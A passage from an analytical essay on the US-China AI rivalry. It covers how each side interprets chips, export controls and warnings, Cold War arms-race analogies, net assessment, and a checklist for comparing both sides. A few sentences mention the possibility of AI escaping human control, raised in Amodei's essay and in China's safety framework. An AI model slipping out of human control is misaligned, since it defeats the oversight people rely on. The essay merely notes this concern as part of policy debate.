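Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, blames some of the mistrust on race framing itself. Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that this framing encourages policymakers to see even defensive or precautionary steps as offensive. Officials could then mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and they would have little time to find out which it was.

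### One chip, four readings

Officials and ordinary internet users can draw different lessons from the same chip. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares what the US government, Chinese state media and online commenters in both countries wrote about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1. DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced specifications that Nvidia made so it could sell to China under American export controls.

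American official documents treated chips as a chokepoint with gaps. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to skirt the export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Chinese state media described the controls as a failed blockade. Xinhua, the state news agency, said DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that they could hold back Chinese AI.

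On Reddit, Americans mostly connected the chip with Nvidia's share price. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025. On the Chinese site Zhihu, engineers celebrated DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. They came closer to a net assessment than either government did, because they considered their own side's weakness as well as its success.

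Officials in both countries have found support for policies they already wanted. If a Chinese laboratory does well with weakened chips, an American official can argue for tighter controls and a Chinese one for more self-reliance. Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race. A bad estimate in an arms race can likewise prompt actions that seem to confirm it.

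Liu and Widder go further and argue that the race described in the commentary is not a fact. Their evidence shows how people talk about DeepSeek, so it can't settle whether the two countries are competing, though their companies plainly are. Reddit and Zhihu users are more interested in technology than most people, so they are a poor guide to what the public in either country thinks.

### Where Chinese assessments are one-sided

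Chinese assessors leave out their own side too. Cai lists China's strength in rare earths and in processing certain minerals as a constraint on American AI, while an American would list it as a weapon China could use. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" but names no change that Beijing should make.

Cai is more careful about money, and reminds Guancha.cn that the 23-to-one gap in private investment leaves out Chinese government funds and infrastructure.

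The military writers in the Lancaster study constantly compared China with the United States, so they took their own side's strength into account. But in the passages the study quotes, they never considered how a Chinese effort to catch up would look from Washington.

Chinese officials have also dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering". They see calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). This suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic warns about the dangers of AI while asking for tighter controls on chips for China. But Anthropic also warned of such dangers in the prospectus for its share offering, which suggests that its warnings aren't just meant to hold China back. That isn't conclusive, since companies have legal reasons to tell investors about risks.

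Treating the American warnings as a trick also requires overlooking Chinese ones. In September 2026 China published a safety framework that describes AI as having a "self-accelerating trend" and raises the question of whether AI could escape human control. DeepSeek's founder co-wrote a paper that describes the behaviour of AI agents as "untrustworthy". Eric Xu of Huawei wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worry Americans, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks".

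*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) argues that Chinese political analysts often misread American motives. In Zhang's view, they look at company accounts and opinion polls, search for a coordinated plot against China, and miss how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs and how bitterly they disagree. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang told a Chinese attendee that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to lead in AI because he believes in democracy. The attendee could hardly believe that this was his only reason.

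Some Chinese engineers have come to see American companies as the threat. In September Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb first. Liu dislikes the race and expects AI to take over much of his work, but feels he has "no choice but to join". Americans who want to race often reason the same way about the Chinese Communist Party.

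Zhang found broad support for Liu's post online, although Chinese readers aren't uniformly hostile. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reported in May that Western writing on AI safety was doing surprisingly well in Chinese technology media. One influential account had published an earnest and accurate summary of an essay by Amodei. Opinion may have become more hostile over the summer, or the two articles may describe different readers.

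### What censorship and secrecy hide

In the same post, Liu broke off a passage about communism because he feared the censors would block it. They left up his attack on Anthropic. One post can't show the censors' general policy, but it illustrates a problem with judging Chinese opinion from what people publish.

Suppose that of 100 Chinese commentators, 50 blame the AI race on Washington alone and 50 blame both governments. If everyone in the first group publishes an article but only half of the second group does, a reader will find 50 articles blaming Washington alone and 25 blaming both. Two thirds of the articles will be one-sided even though the commentators are evenly divided.

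Censors allow some criticism. Chinese authors have written openly that their army lags behind in AI, perhaps because this supports the case for spending more. Arguing that China's own build-up had provoked the United States would probably be riskier. Official rules also limit what Chinese chatbots will discuss. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* cites a 2023 law that forbids AI-generated content "harming the nation's image". A Chinese student who asks DeepSeek how China's program looks from abroad may therefore get an incomplete answer.

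Public statements by senior officials are hard to interpret for the same reason. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen's greatest concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could upset social stability, and he didn't mention human extinction. He may not be worried about it, or he may not want to discuss it in public.

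Outsiders can read far more about the American program than about the Chinese one, but secrecy hides parts of both. The Lancaster researchers could read only open articles, which don't represent the Chinese military's official position. In one of Thorbecke's columns, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many in the West underestimate China's progress towards AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. On the American side, the January strategy for military AI has a classified annex.

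### The same steps in two descriptions

The table sets American and Chinese descriptions of the same steps side by side. Some speakers are officials, while others speak only for a company or themselves. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* is the source for Anthropic's February 2026 accusation that three Chinese companies had copied its models through large numbers of fraudulent accounts.

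| How Americans describe it | How Chinese describe it |
|---|---|
| Chip export controls keep adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation (*America's AI Action Plan*) | Chip export controls are an attempt to "strangle" Chinese industry (Xinhua, in Liu and Widder) |
| DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips shows that the controls leak (House committee, in Liu and Widder) | DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips shows that the controls have failed (Xinhua, in Liu and Widder) |
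| Exporting American AI will build an "enduring global alliance" (*America's AI Action Plan*) | Exporting American AI is a bid to dominate the world's AI ecosystem (Cai, in Guancha.cn) |
| The Third Offset was a way to regain a military edge (Kania) | The Third Offset was a way to widen the gap with opponents (Wang, in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*) |
| Chinese companies improved their models through "industrial-scale" copying (Anthropic, in Jamestown Foundation) | Chinese companies now contribute to open-source AI instead of only benefiting from it (Xinhua, in Liu and Widder) |
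| Warnings about advanced AI reflect "existential" dangers (company researchers, in Thorbecke) | Warnings about advanced AI are "fearmongering" meant to hold China back (Beijing, in Thorbecke) |

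## How can one tell a reacting rival from a determined one?

Whether American chip controls protect the United States or provoke China depends partly on what China would do without them. A determined China would work just as hard to build its AI industry without the controls, so they might at least slow it down, whereas a reacting China would have done less if nobody had tried to stop it.

### The case for putting the threat first

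Some analysts deliberately study the rival first because a mistake about an enemy may be fatal, while their own side can be studied later. Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* blames the First World War largely on an arms race and the Second on the lack of one. In 1979 Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, told Congress that Soviet spending had shown no response to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Studying one's own posture would explain little about a rival like that.

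Because of secrecy, outsiders can read much less about China's program than about the American one, so a large project could more easily go unnoticed in China.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, extend this argument to treaties. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey an AI treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. In a section largely written by the AI model Claude, they add that the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, so inspectors would have nothing to count. They want the United States to keep chips from China and move "as quickly as possible".

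Planning for a determined rival can make sense even if the rival probably isn't one. Suppose that holding back against a determined rival would do 90 units of harm, while racing against a reacting rival would do 10 by starting a needless race. If p is the chance that the rival is determined, the expected harm is 90p from holding back and 10(1 − p) from racing, so racing is the better choice whenever p is above 10%.

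Cold War analysts often failed to separate how likely a threat was from whether to prepare for it. Garthoff writes that the decision to prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one belonged to policymakers, but nobody asked them directly, and analysts made it themselves by hedging their estimates. Leaders can prepare for a threat with a 10% probability without anyone telling them the probability is 90%.

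Unlike Dodge and Hochberg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that AI was starting to build its own successors and might advance faster than people's ability to control it. But he would let companies in democracies give up no more than their lead over projects linked to the Communist Party. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", because Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and even if nothing went wrong, China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies.

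On this view, a side can be only as careful as its estimate of the rival allows. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Estimates of the American lead in public models run from about three to eight months, so using up the lead would not provide that much time. He would need a longer lead or China's cooperation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for both, calling for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line" on export controls.

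In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel doubts that much cooperation is possible and wants the United States to extend its lead as far as it can. Drexel thinks even near-equality is dangerous, because an uncooperative China would drag both countries into a race to the bottom on safety and ethics. On this view, the race has already begun, so Americans can't avoid it by staying out.

### Replies to the case

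In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what China would be leading in. A Chinese lead would matter if, say, it let China attack American weapons through their software and the Americans could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. A slightly higher place on a leaderboard wouldn't give China that ability.

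Amodei's supporters could answer that a government that waits for proof of such a specific danger may act too late, especially if AI progress is speeding up. But they would still have to explain how a lead in AI models becomes military power. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the essay, because Amodei fears that AI may escape human control but assumes in the passage on China that it will obey whichever state owns it.

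A large American lead could be dangerous too. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Drexel sees danger in near-equality and Bauschard in a runaway lead. Both could be right, and the period when one country is about to pull away might be more dangerous than either.

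The calculation above also changes if racing causes accidents. Suppose hurried developers do 40 units of harm whichever kind of rival they face. The expected harm from racing is then 40 + 10(1 − p), so racing is better only if p is above 50%. Whether the rival is determined hardly mattered to the decision when the threshold was 10%, but it matters a great deal at 50%. Amodei and Drexel would reply that a careless rival causes accidents too, which would make holding back more harmful and lower the threshold again.

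Export controls and cooperation may also work against each other. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry took the September essay as further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. But the White House has pursued some cooperation without giving up the controls. Amodei notes that it has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

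Dodge and Hochberg's argument has a different weakness. They say China is interested in AI arms control because it plans to cheat and, being behind, would like everyone else to slow down. They may be right, but they would presumably treat a refusal to negotiate as hostile too, so no answer from China could change their minds. They also cite a hacking campaign in which a Chinese state-backed group used Claude against about 30 targets. This shows that China spies on the United States, but they don't compare it with American spying on China, so a reader can't tell whether it is a sign of unusual hostility.

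### Wohlstetter's challenge

Many Americans in the late 1960s believed that the two superpowers' nuclear programs drove each other. Robert McNamara, then the defence secretary, said in 1967 that a build-up on either side would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". Albert Wohlstetter disputed this in a 1974 article, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*

According to *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021), Wohlstetter showed that American officials tended to underestimate how fast the Soviet Union would deploy nuclear forces. If the United States had been overreacting to exaggerated threats, its forecasts should have been too high. Wohlstetter thought officials erred in both directions and that neither kind of error had to lead to bigger budgets. In his view, the superpowers were competing over interests that really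 conflicted.

American spending did not look like a race either. Trachtenberg and colleagues report that US defence spending fell by 38% in real terms from 1968 to 1978, while Soviet nuclear forces grew enormously. According to the Hudson Institute, the number of American nuclear weapons fell by 30% between 1967 and 1983. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but conceded that each country was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programs.

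Wohlstetter was right that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s were far too low. But this doesn't show that the Soviet Union was determined to build regardless of what the United States did, because an analyst who overlooked its reaction to the American build-up would also have forecast too few missiles.

Critics also questioned whether the late 1960s were typical. In The New York Review of Books, a former special assistant to President Eisenhower conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of those years, but argued that over twenty years the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the worst-case estimate, and that officials had often armed against the worst case as if it were the probable one.

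The essay's main example is missile defence. In the early 1960s Pentagon officials thought a site near Leningrad was part of a huge Soviet missile defence system, and used it to justify putting several warheads on each American missile. The site was probably for shooting down aircraft, and the Soviet Union abandoned it. Officials then cited a system around Moscow, but work on it slowed in 1967. After that they cited a network that turned out to be ordinary air defences. The United States still began deploying missiles with independently aimed warheads in 1970. The essay concludes that throughout the 1960s the United States was "mainly competing against itself".

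Little of this would have shown up in total spending, because new warheads on existing missiles cost much less than a new missile force. The 38% fall also starts in 1968, at the height of the Vietnam War, so the end of that war accounts for much of it. Budgets are therefore a poor measure of whether two nuclear programs are driving each other.

Trachtenberg and colleagues dispute the claim that American programs were the main cause of Soviet ones, though they don't deny that the two countries influenced each other. They found no evidence that American restraint led to Soviet restraint. They mostly interviewed former American officials, who are better witnesses to American motives than to Soviet ones. But they also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment that drew on interviews with former Soviet officials. It found that the Soviet Union responded to American advances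 in the quality of weapons, while the quantity it built depended mainly on its own arms industry, which wanted steady production.

A rival can be reacting in one respect and determined in another. An official history of the US-Soviet arms competition, written for the Pentagon in 1981, found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected both action-reaction cycles and "inexorable Soviet designs" as general explanations.

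### Three tests

An observation helps distinguish a reacting rival from a determined one only if the two would behave differently, as the Bayes' rule example showed. Seeing a rival build is weak evidence because either kind might build. The table gives three better tests and the main ways each can fail.

| Question | Reacting rival | Determined rival | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its effort follow one's own in time? | It speeds up after one's own side does | It keeps to its own schedule | Both sides may respond to the same invention |
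| Does it slow down when one slows down? | It slows down too | It carries on, or speeds up | It may not believe in the restraint, or may still be catching up |
| Does it accept costly limits? | It accepts them if they bind both sides | It refuses, or signs and cheats | It may give up something it no longer wants |

The date that matters for timing is when a government decided on a program. Trachtenberg and colleagues point out that weapons often take years or even decades to reach production. A rival's missile that appears a year after an American one may come from a decision made before either existed.

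Holding back to see whether the rival does too is the most tempting test, and perhaps the easiest to misread. Suppose one country stops building at 1,000 missiles, while its rival has 400, wants to match it and adds 200 a year. The rival will keep building for three years. If the first country also scraps 200 missiles when it stops, the rival will still build for two years. An official could truthfully report that "when we cut, they build", even though the rival's target depends entirely on the first country's total.

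Americans had this argument while Soviet missile forces were growing. According to Time, supporters of arms control in the US administration believed that the Soviet Union wanted only to catch up before it negotiated, and a leading Soviet expert on America encouraged that view. Intelligence experts answered that Soviet forces would overtake American ones if current programs continued. Both groups expected the Soviet Union to keep building for the time being, so only its behaviour after it caught up could show which was right. Even that test depended on what was counted, because the Soviet Union led in launchers for years while it still trailed in warheads.

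A rival may also speed up because one's own side has slowed down. In 1969 Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute estimated that the Soviet Union spent $16 billion to $18 billion a year on strategic forces and the United States half that. Foster suggested that if the Soviet increase was a reaction at all, it was to American cuts. Richard Perle, who served in the Reagan administration, later argued that McNamara's decision to stop at 1,000 Minuteman missiles had helped the Soviet Union by giving it a fixed number of targets to plan against.

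An agreement is evidence of a rival's aims only if keeping it means giving up something the rival values. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all its SS-20s, give up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and let in inspectors. A government bent on superiority would hardly have accepted those terms. Trachtenberg and colleagues credit the treaty to the American missiles that NATO had stationed in Europe, an explanation that would fit the deterrence model. But by then Mikhail Gorbachev had replaced the leaders who ordered the SS-20s, so the treaty is poor evidence of what kind of rival the Soviet Union had been ten years earlier.

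Other agreements shifted the competition to whatever they restricted less. The arms treaties of the 1970s limited launchers more strictly than warheads, which encouraged the Soviet Union to put more warheads on its largest missiles. A rival can comply with a limit on one weapon and put the same effort into another.

### Soviet biological weapons after 1969

The Soviet Union's biological weapons program is the strongest evidence for people who put the threat first. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, but at about the same time it greatly expanded its own program, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat.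 Western governments learned how large the program was only after one of its institute directors defected in 1989.

The Soviet Union looks like a determined rival in biological weapons, because its program began in the 1920s, well before the American one, and grew after the American one ended. Soviet leaders gave up almost nothing by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections, so it would have been a serious mistake for an American to take their signature as a sign of good faith.

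It is less clear why the program grew. Some of the people who ran it seem to have believed that the United States was secretly continuing its own work, and American double agents may have encouraged this belief by passing false hints to Moscow. If Soviet leaders believed it too, they were reacting to an American program that didn't exist, which looks the same as determination from the outside. Soviet biologists also had reason to promote the work because it brought money and modern equipment to a field that had fallen behind.

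The right policy didn't depend on whether the Soviet leaders were determined or merely mistaken, because in either case American restraint and an unverified treaty were not enough to stop them. But the United States lost less than one might expect from being deceived for twenty years, because it had given up a weapon for which it saw little use and had kept its nuclear deterrent. One-sided restraint is a much greater risk for a country that believes, as Amodei does, that a rival with better AI could dominate it.

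### China's 2017 AI plan

China's interest in AI predates the events that seem to have prompted its national AI plan. The plan came out in July 2017, sixteen months after AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol and nine months after the first of the American reports that seem to have influenced it. But a Chinese government plan for internet industries had already listed AI as a priority in July 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten any champion.

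AlphaGo also shows how the timing of spending increases can mislead. American, European and Chinese officials all saw the same striking demonstration and had reason to expect more from AI afterwards. If they all then increased their spending, each may have been responding to AlphaGo rather than to the others.

The years after 2017 are a poor test of how China would respond to American restraint, because from Beijing the American program would not have appeared to slow down. The Trump administration took little interest in AI policy during its first year and a half, but American companies were still spending heavily on AI and the Pentagon was still interested in it. China pressed on during this period, and an American who looked only at the administration's policy could have concluded that China was determined.

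The third question has no answer for those years because nobody was asking China to accept limits on AI that would require real sacrifices. As of early 2025, Mateusz judged that China wasn't particularly eager to race for a decisive advantage but badly wanted broad strength in AI, and that a large American project might change its aims. On this view, China would be determined to have a strong AI industry, but anything it pursued beyond that may be a reaction to the United States. The evidence fits this view but is too thin to rule out greater ambitions.

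### Chinese chipmaking before and after 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the best AI chips and from much of the equipment for making them. According to Transformer, the administration's chip policy came partly from the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. China's efforts to make its own chips were already well under way, so one can compare those efforts before and after the controls.

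China's main state investment fund for the industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan. Only the other 44 billion, or 13% of the actual total, is above the earlier trend. By this measure, China looks mostly determined.

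But the earlier trend may itself include a reaction. The United States had briefly cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019, a few months before the fund's second round. Even the first round came a year after Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies exploited American technology. There have been only three rounds, each after a possible American provocation, so nobody can say how large the fund would have been without the provocations. The fund is also only part of what China spends on chips.

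China's technical progress is also hard to explain as a reaction to the 2022 controls. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, was already producing some 7-nanometre chips, an advanced type, by the summer before the controls. The controls can't have caused this, though earlier restrictions on Huawei and on SMIC itself may have encouraged it.

The clearest change was in what Chinese companies wanted. Before the restrictions, a Chinese company that needed advanced chips could usually buy better ones abroad, whatever its government thought about self-reliance. Afterwards, many companies depended on a Chinese supplier succeeding. The state seems to have been determined from early on, while private customers were reacting to the restrictions. An American forecast based only on state plans would have missed those customers.

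Lifting the controls might not reveal how much they had mattered. Chinese companies now know that Washington can cut them off, so they might go on paying for Chinese alternatives even if they could buy American chips again. They would then look determined, even though American policy had prompted their behavior.

### When looking at oneself misleads

Analysts who study their own country closely can make a different mistake if they assume that a rival will act the same way. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) recounts that American estimators in the 1950s forecast a large Soviet bomber fleet partly because they assumed that the Soviet Union would follow the American lead, although the Soviets had little experience of long-range bombing.

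This kind of mirror-imaging can also make a rival look less dangerous than it is. American officials who thought biological weapons had little military use could easily assume that Soviet generals thought so too.

Garthoff advised treating the American missile force as a guide to what the Soviet Union might want, which comes close to mirror-imaging. This would have improved the forecasts of the 1960s, but the same reasoning about bombers had made those of the 1950s worse. The United States' own choices are a reasonable first guess at what a rival will choose, but the guess needs support from the rival's history, geography and armed services.

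People who study their own side closely can also come to see everything a rival does as a response to it. Trachtenberg and colleagues accuse critics of American nuclear programs of assuming that American behaviour determines everyone else's "for good or ill". If the 1995 study is right, Soviet factories produced missiles partly because managers wanted to keep their production lines running. The United States was always doing something, so an analyst looking for an American action behind each new missile would have found one every time.

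Chinese officials may have mirror-imaged when they read Amodei's essay, assuming that the US works the way China does. Stan points out that the commerce ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. In China, the head of a leading AI company would be unlikely to publish a plan for dealing with a foreign rival without official approval, so a Chinese official might assume that Amodei had approval too. Amodei also wrote that he agreed with the US treasury secretary about the danger of a Chinese lead, which makes the mistake, if it was one, understandable.

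## Can assessing both sides together correct the error?

American intelligence officers left their own country out of Cold War estimates partly because judging it wasn't their job. Garthoff writes that from the late 1940s they assessed Soviet forces, while the armed services reserved the right to judge how American forces would perform against them. Anyone who wants a two-sided assessment of AI therefore has to decide who may write it as well as what it should cover.

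The division had practical reasons. A paper that shows how American forces would fare in a war also shows where they are weak, so few people should see it. But the same secrecy can stop anyone from seeing all the evidence. Paul Bracken's *Net Assessment: A Practical Guide* (2006) gives an example from the 1950s, when Soviet heavy bombers had such unreliable engines that few could have reached the United States. Only a handful of people in American intelligence knew this, and they couldn't tell the analysts at RAND who were studying the Soviet nuclear threat. RAND's studies therefore overstated Soviet strength, and their readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect anything was missing.

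### The dispute of 1979–81

Stansfield Turner, President Carter's director of central intelligence, went beyond assessing the Soviet side alone in the 1979 estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, issued in March 1980. Earlier estimates had mostly listed weapons and their characteristics. Turner added what he called "quasi-dynamic indicators" of what the forces could accomplish.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a list showed 2,000 Soviet warheads and 1,000 American missile silos. That would look alarming. A dynamic indicator would show what was left after an attack. If two warheads aimed at each silo destroyed it 80% of the time, about 200 missiles would survive, along with every submarine at sea, and a Soviet general would have to expect the United States to retaliate with them.

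Soviet forces looked less capable on Turner's indicators, and their commanders seemed to have less reason for confidence. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency and all the services' intelligence chiefs strongly objected. The next estimate, in December 1980, was the first to contain two complete sets of key judgments, one from Turner and one from the military intelligence chiefs. The chiefs argued that Turner's figures were misleading about trends and that such comparisons belonged in the Defense Department, with intelligence as "a full partner". They offered no comparison of their own. Turner replied that the national interest would suffer if the department controlled every comparison of its own forces with those of other countries.

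Both sides had a point. Armed services that want more money have a reason to describe themselves as weak, but intelligence officers who judge American forces are also judging the policies of the government they work for. Turner's successor, William Casey, claimed the same right in an October 1981 estimate of how the Soviet Union might respond to improvements in American nuclear forces, and the military chiefs dissented again. The agencies then returned to a compromise from the early 1960s, in which the CIA would work more closely with the Pentagon's net assessors and keep comparisons of American and Soviet forces out of NIEs.

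The compromise didn't keep out every judgment about the American side. In 1983 intelligence officers wrote that the United States had "faltered in the 1970s" while Soviet programs continued, and the Pentagon didn't object. The chiefs may have seen a difference between a remark about past policy and a calculation of how forces would perform. It probably also mattered that the remark made the threat look larger, while Turner's calculations had made it look smaller.

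Turner's comparisons were only partly right. The chiefs thought Soviet leaders were confident that the nuclear balance had moved in their favour, and Garthoff finds that the Soviet leaders weren't. But Turner also expected Soviet strength relative to the United States to peak in the early to middle 1980s, which now looks doubtful. The agencies were overestimating the accuracy of Soviet missiles in those years, and adding American forces to the comparison couldn't correct that error.

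The assessment of civil defence was a clearer success. Team B and the Air Force had argued that Soviet shelters and evacuation plans were part of a strategy to survive and win a nuclear war. The CIA calculated how many people an attack would immediately kill or injure, because counting shelters could not settle the question. With little or no preparation, the Soviet Union would suffer about 120 million casualties, including 85 million deaths. Full urban shelters would reduce the deaths to 60 million, and combining shelters with evacuation of the cities would reduce them to 15 million.

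The CIA concluded that civil defence wouldn't embolden Soviet leaders to risk nuclear war. The military agencies disagreed in the 1979 estimate, but a year later the subject took up one paragraph and nobody dissented. The alarm had depended on assessing Soviet shelters without considering the American weapons they were supposed to withstand.

### How net assessment works

Bracken explains that "net" in "net assessment" has the same sense as in "net profit". A business subtracts its costs from its revenue, and a net assessor considers what each side's actions achieve once the other side's are taken into account. The method grew out of a need to connect American defence policy with opponents' likely reactions. Its practitioners rarely recommend a strategy, since that is the policymaker's job. They make little use of game theory and pay more attention to how large organisations behave.

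Analysts who assess both sides together look for trends over decades because dangerous changes can be too slow to notice from one year to the next. Bracken's example is the number of Chinese missiles facing Taiwan, which rose from almost none to more than 800 over twenty years. These analysts also look for asymmetries, or differences in how the two sides compete. In the 1970s General Motors watched Ford and Chrysler, which built cars much as it did, and missed Toyota and Nissan, which managed production and inventory differently. An American who ranks Chinese laboratories only by how close they are to AGI could make a similar mistake if China gains most from putting cheaper models into factories.

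Doctrine and habit matter as well. Bracken writes that Soviet design bureaus with political influence or famous teams received more than their share of money, so an analyst who saw a careful plan behind every weapon would misread Soviet strategy. Net assessors use scenarios and war games to explore how such organisations might act in a crisis. In a game about AI, one team could play Chinese officials who learn that an American company has a powerful model it won't release. The players' choices might reveal a response that nobody had considered, though they wouldn't predict what Beijing would do.

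These methods suit messy problems because they don't require precise equations. But this also means two competent assessors can reach different answers, and it's hard to show afterwards which one used the method properly.

### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

President Nixon created the Office of Net Assessment in 1973, and Andrew Marshall ran it until 2015. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says its original task was to give the defence secretary independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including American disadvantages. Bracken credits net assessors with recognising in the 1980s that Asia would become an area of strategic competition, when Korea seemed to be the only immediate security problem there. He had worked with them for many years, so he is not a neutral source.

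Critics of the office can point to Marshall's contribution to Team B, whose members studied Soviet aims without attempting a net assessment. Commitment to the method evidently didn't prevent one-sided work. Senator Chuck Grassley complained for years that the office wasted money and did little for national defence. The Independent reports his claim that closing it would save more than $20 million a year, about one dollar in every 42,500 that the Pentagon spends. The office is secretive, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it was worth the money.

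The American office was set up to think about foreign reactions, but its own ideas also became part of what Chinese officers were reacting to. Marshall was a leading figure behind the "revolution in military affairs", the idea that new technology was transforming war. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015) quotes Chen Zhou, the main author of several Chinese defence white papers, who called Marshall "our great hero" and said that Chinese officers "translated every word he wrote".

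On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025) reported the same day that, according to the Pentagon's spokesman, the department would rebuild the office to fit its priorities. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school, warned that the closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term concerns and make miscalculation with China more likely.

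Hegseth restored the office that October but downgraded it and cut its budget, according to a Washington Post story cited in *Office of Net Assessment* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Department of Defense (2026) put "Net Assessment" among the former and disestablished positions in its June 2026 list of key officials. Most likely, the office still exists but its director no longer counts as a senior official. If so, the people whose job is to compare both sides now have less money and probably less access to the secretary than before the closure.

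### A checklist for AI

A two-sided assessment of AI wouldn't need to be long. The table sketches what it might contain.

| Item | What the assessor does | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Same measures | Gives both countries the same tests and counts money, chips and users in the same way | Choosing whichever measure shows a threat, or a comfortable lead |
| Same dates | Compares both programs on one day, and notes when each government made its decisions | Mistaking a new release for a lasting change |
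| Same rule for failures | Counts announced projects for both, or estimates how many will fail for both | Assuming that every foreign project works |
| Unreleased work | Includes models that companies at home use but haven't released, and gives a range for the rival's | Treating public models as the whole program |
| View from outside | Describes the home program from what the rival can see, using the rival's own yardsticks | Assuming that the rival knows one's intentions |
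| Expected reply | Forecasts the rival's response to each step before taking it | Treating the threat as given |

CAISI already comes close on the first item, since it tests Chinese and American models on the same tasks. The Pentagon might find such testing harder. The 2026 defence authorisation act bars it from using DeepSeek's models, although the secretary can grant waivers for research and evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

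Unreleased work is hard to assess on both sides. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out that China also has models the public can't use, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than it looks. American assessors can at least ask American companies what they have, but the companies may not want to answer because the information is valuable to competitors and could affect how the government regulates them.

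In a June 1988 paper, CIA analysts showed how useful it can be to apply a rival's methods. They used Soviet methods to calculate the damage that American forces could do in retaliation for a Soviet attack. By that measure, American retaliatory power had grown during the 1970s, when the United States had supposedly faltered, and could nearly double again by the end of the 1980s. The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders no longer thought they could win a nuclear war, and they anticipated Gorbachev's unilateral cuts.

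The expected reply can change the value of a policy a good deal. Suppose that a new export control would set Chinese laboratories back six months if nobody in China responded. Assessors think there is a 50% chance that Chinese companies would find ways to regain four of those months, a 30% chance that they would regain one and a 20% chance that they would regain none. The expected reply is

(0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 2.3 months

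so the net gain is 3.7 months, not six. The policy might still be worth it. Writing the forecast down beforehand also lets officials check it later. If Chinese laboratories regained five months, the assessors would know that they had underestimated the reply, and couldn't so easily put the whole recovery down to China's long-standing ambition.

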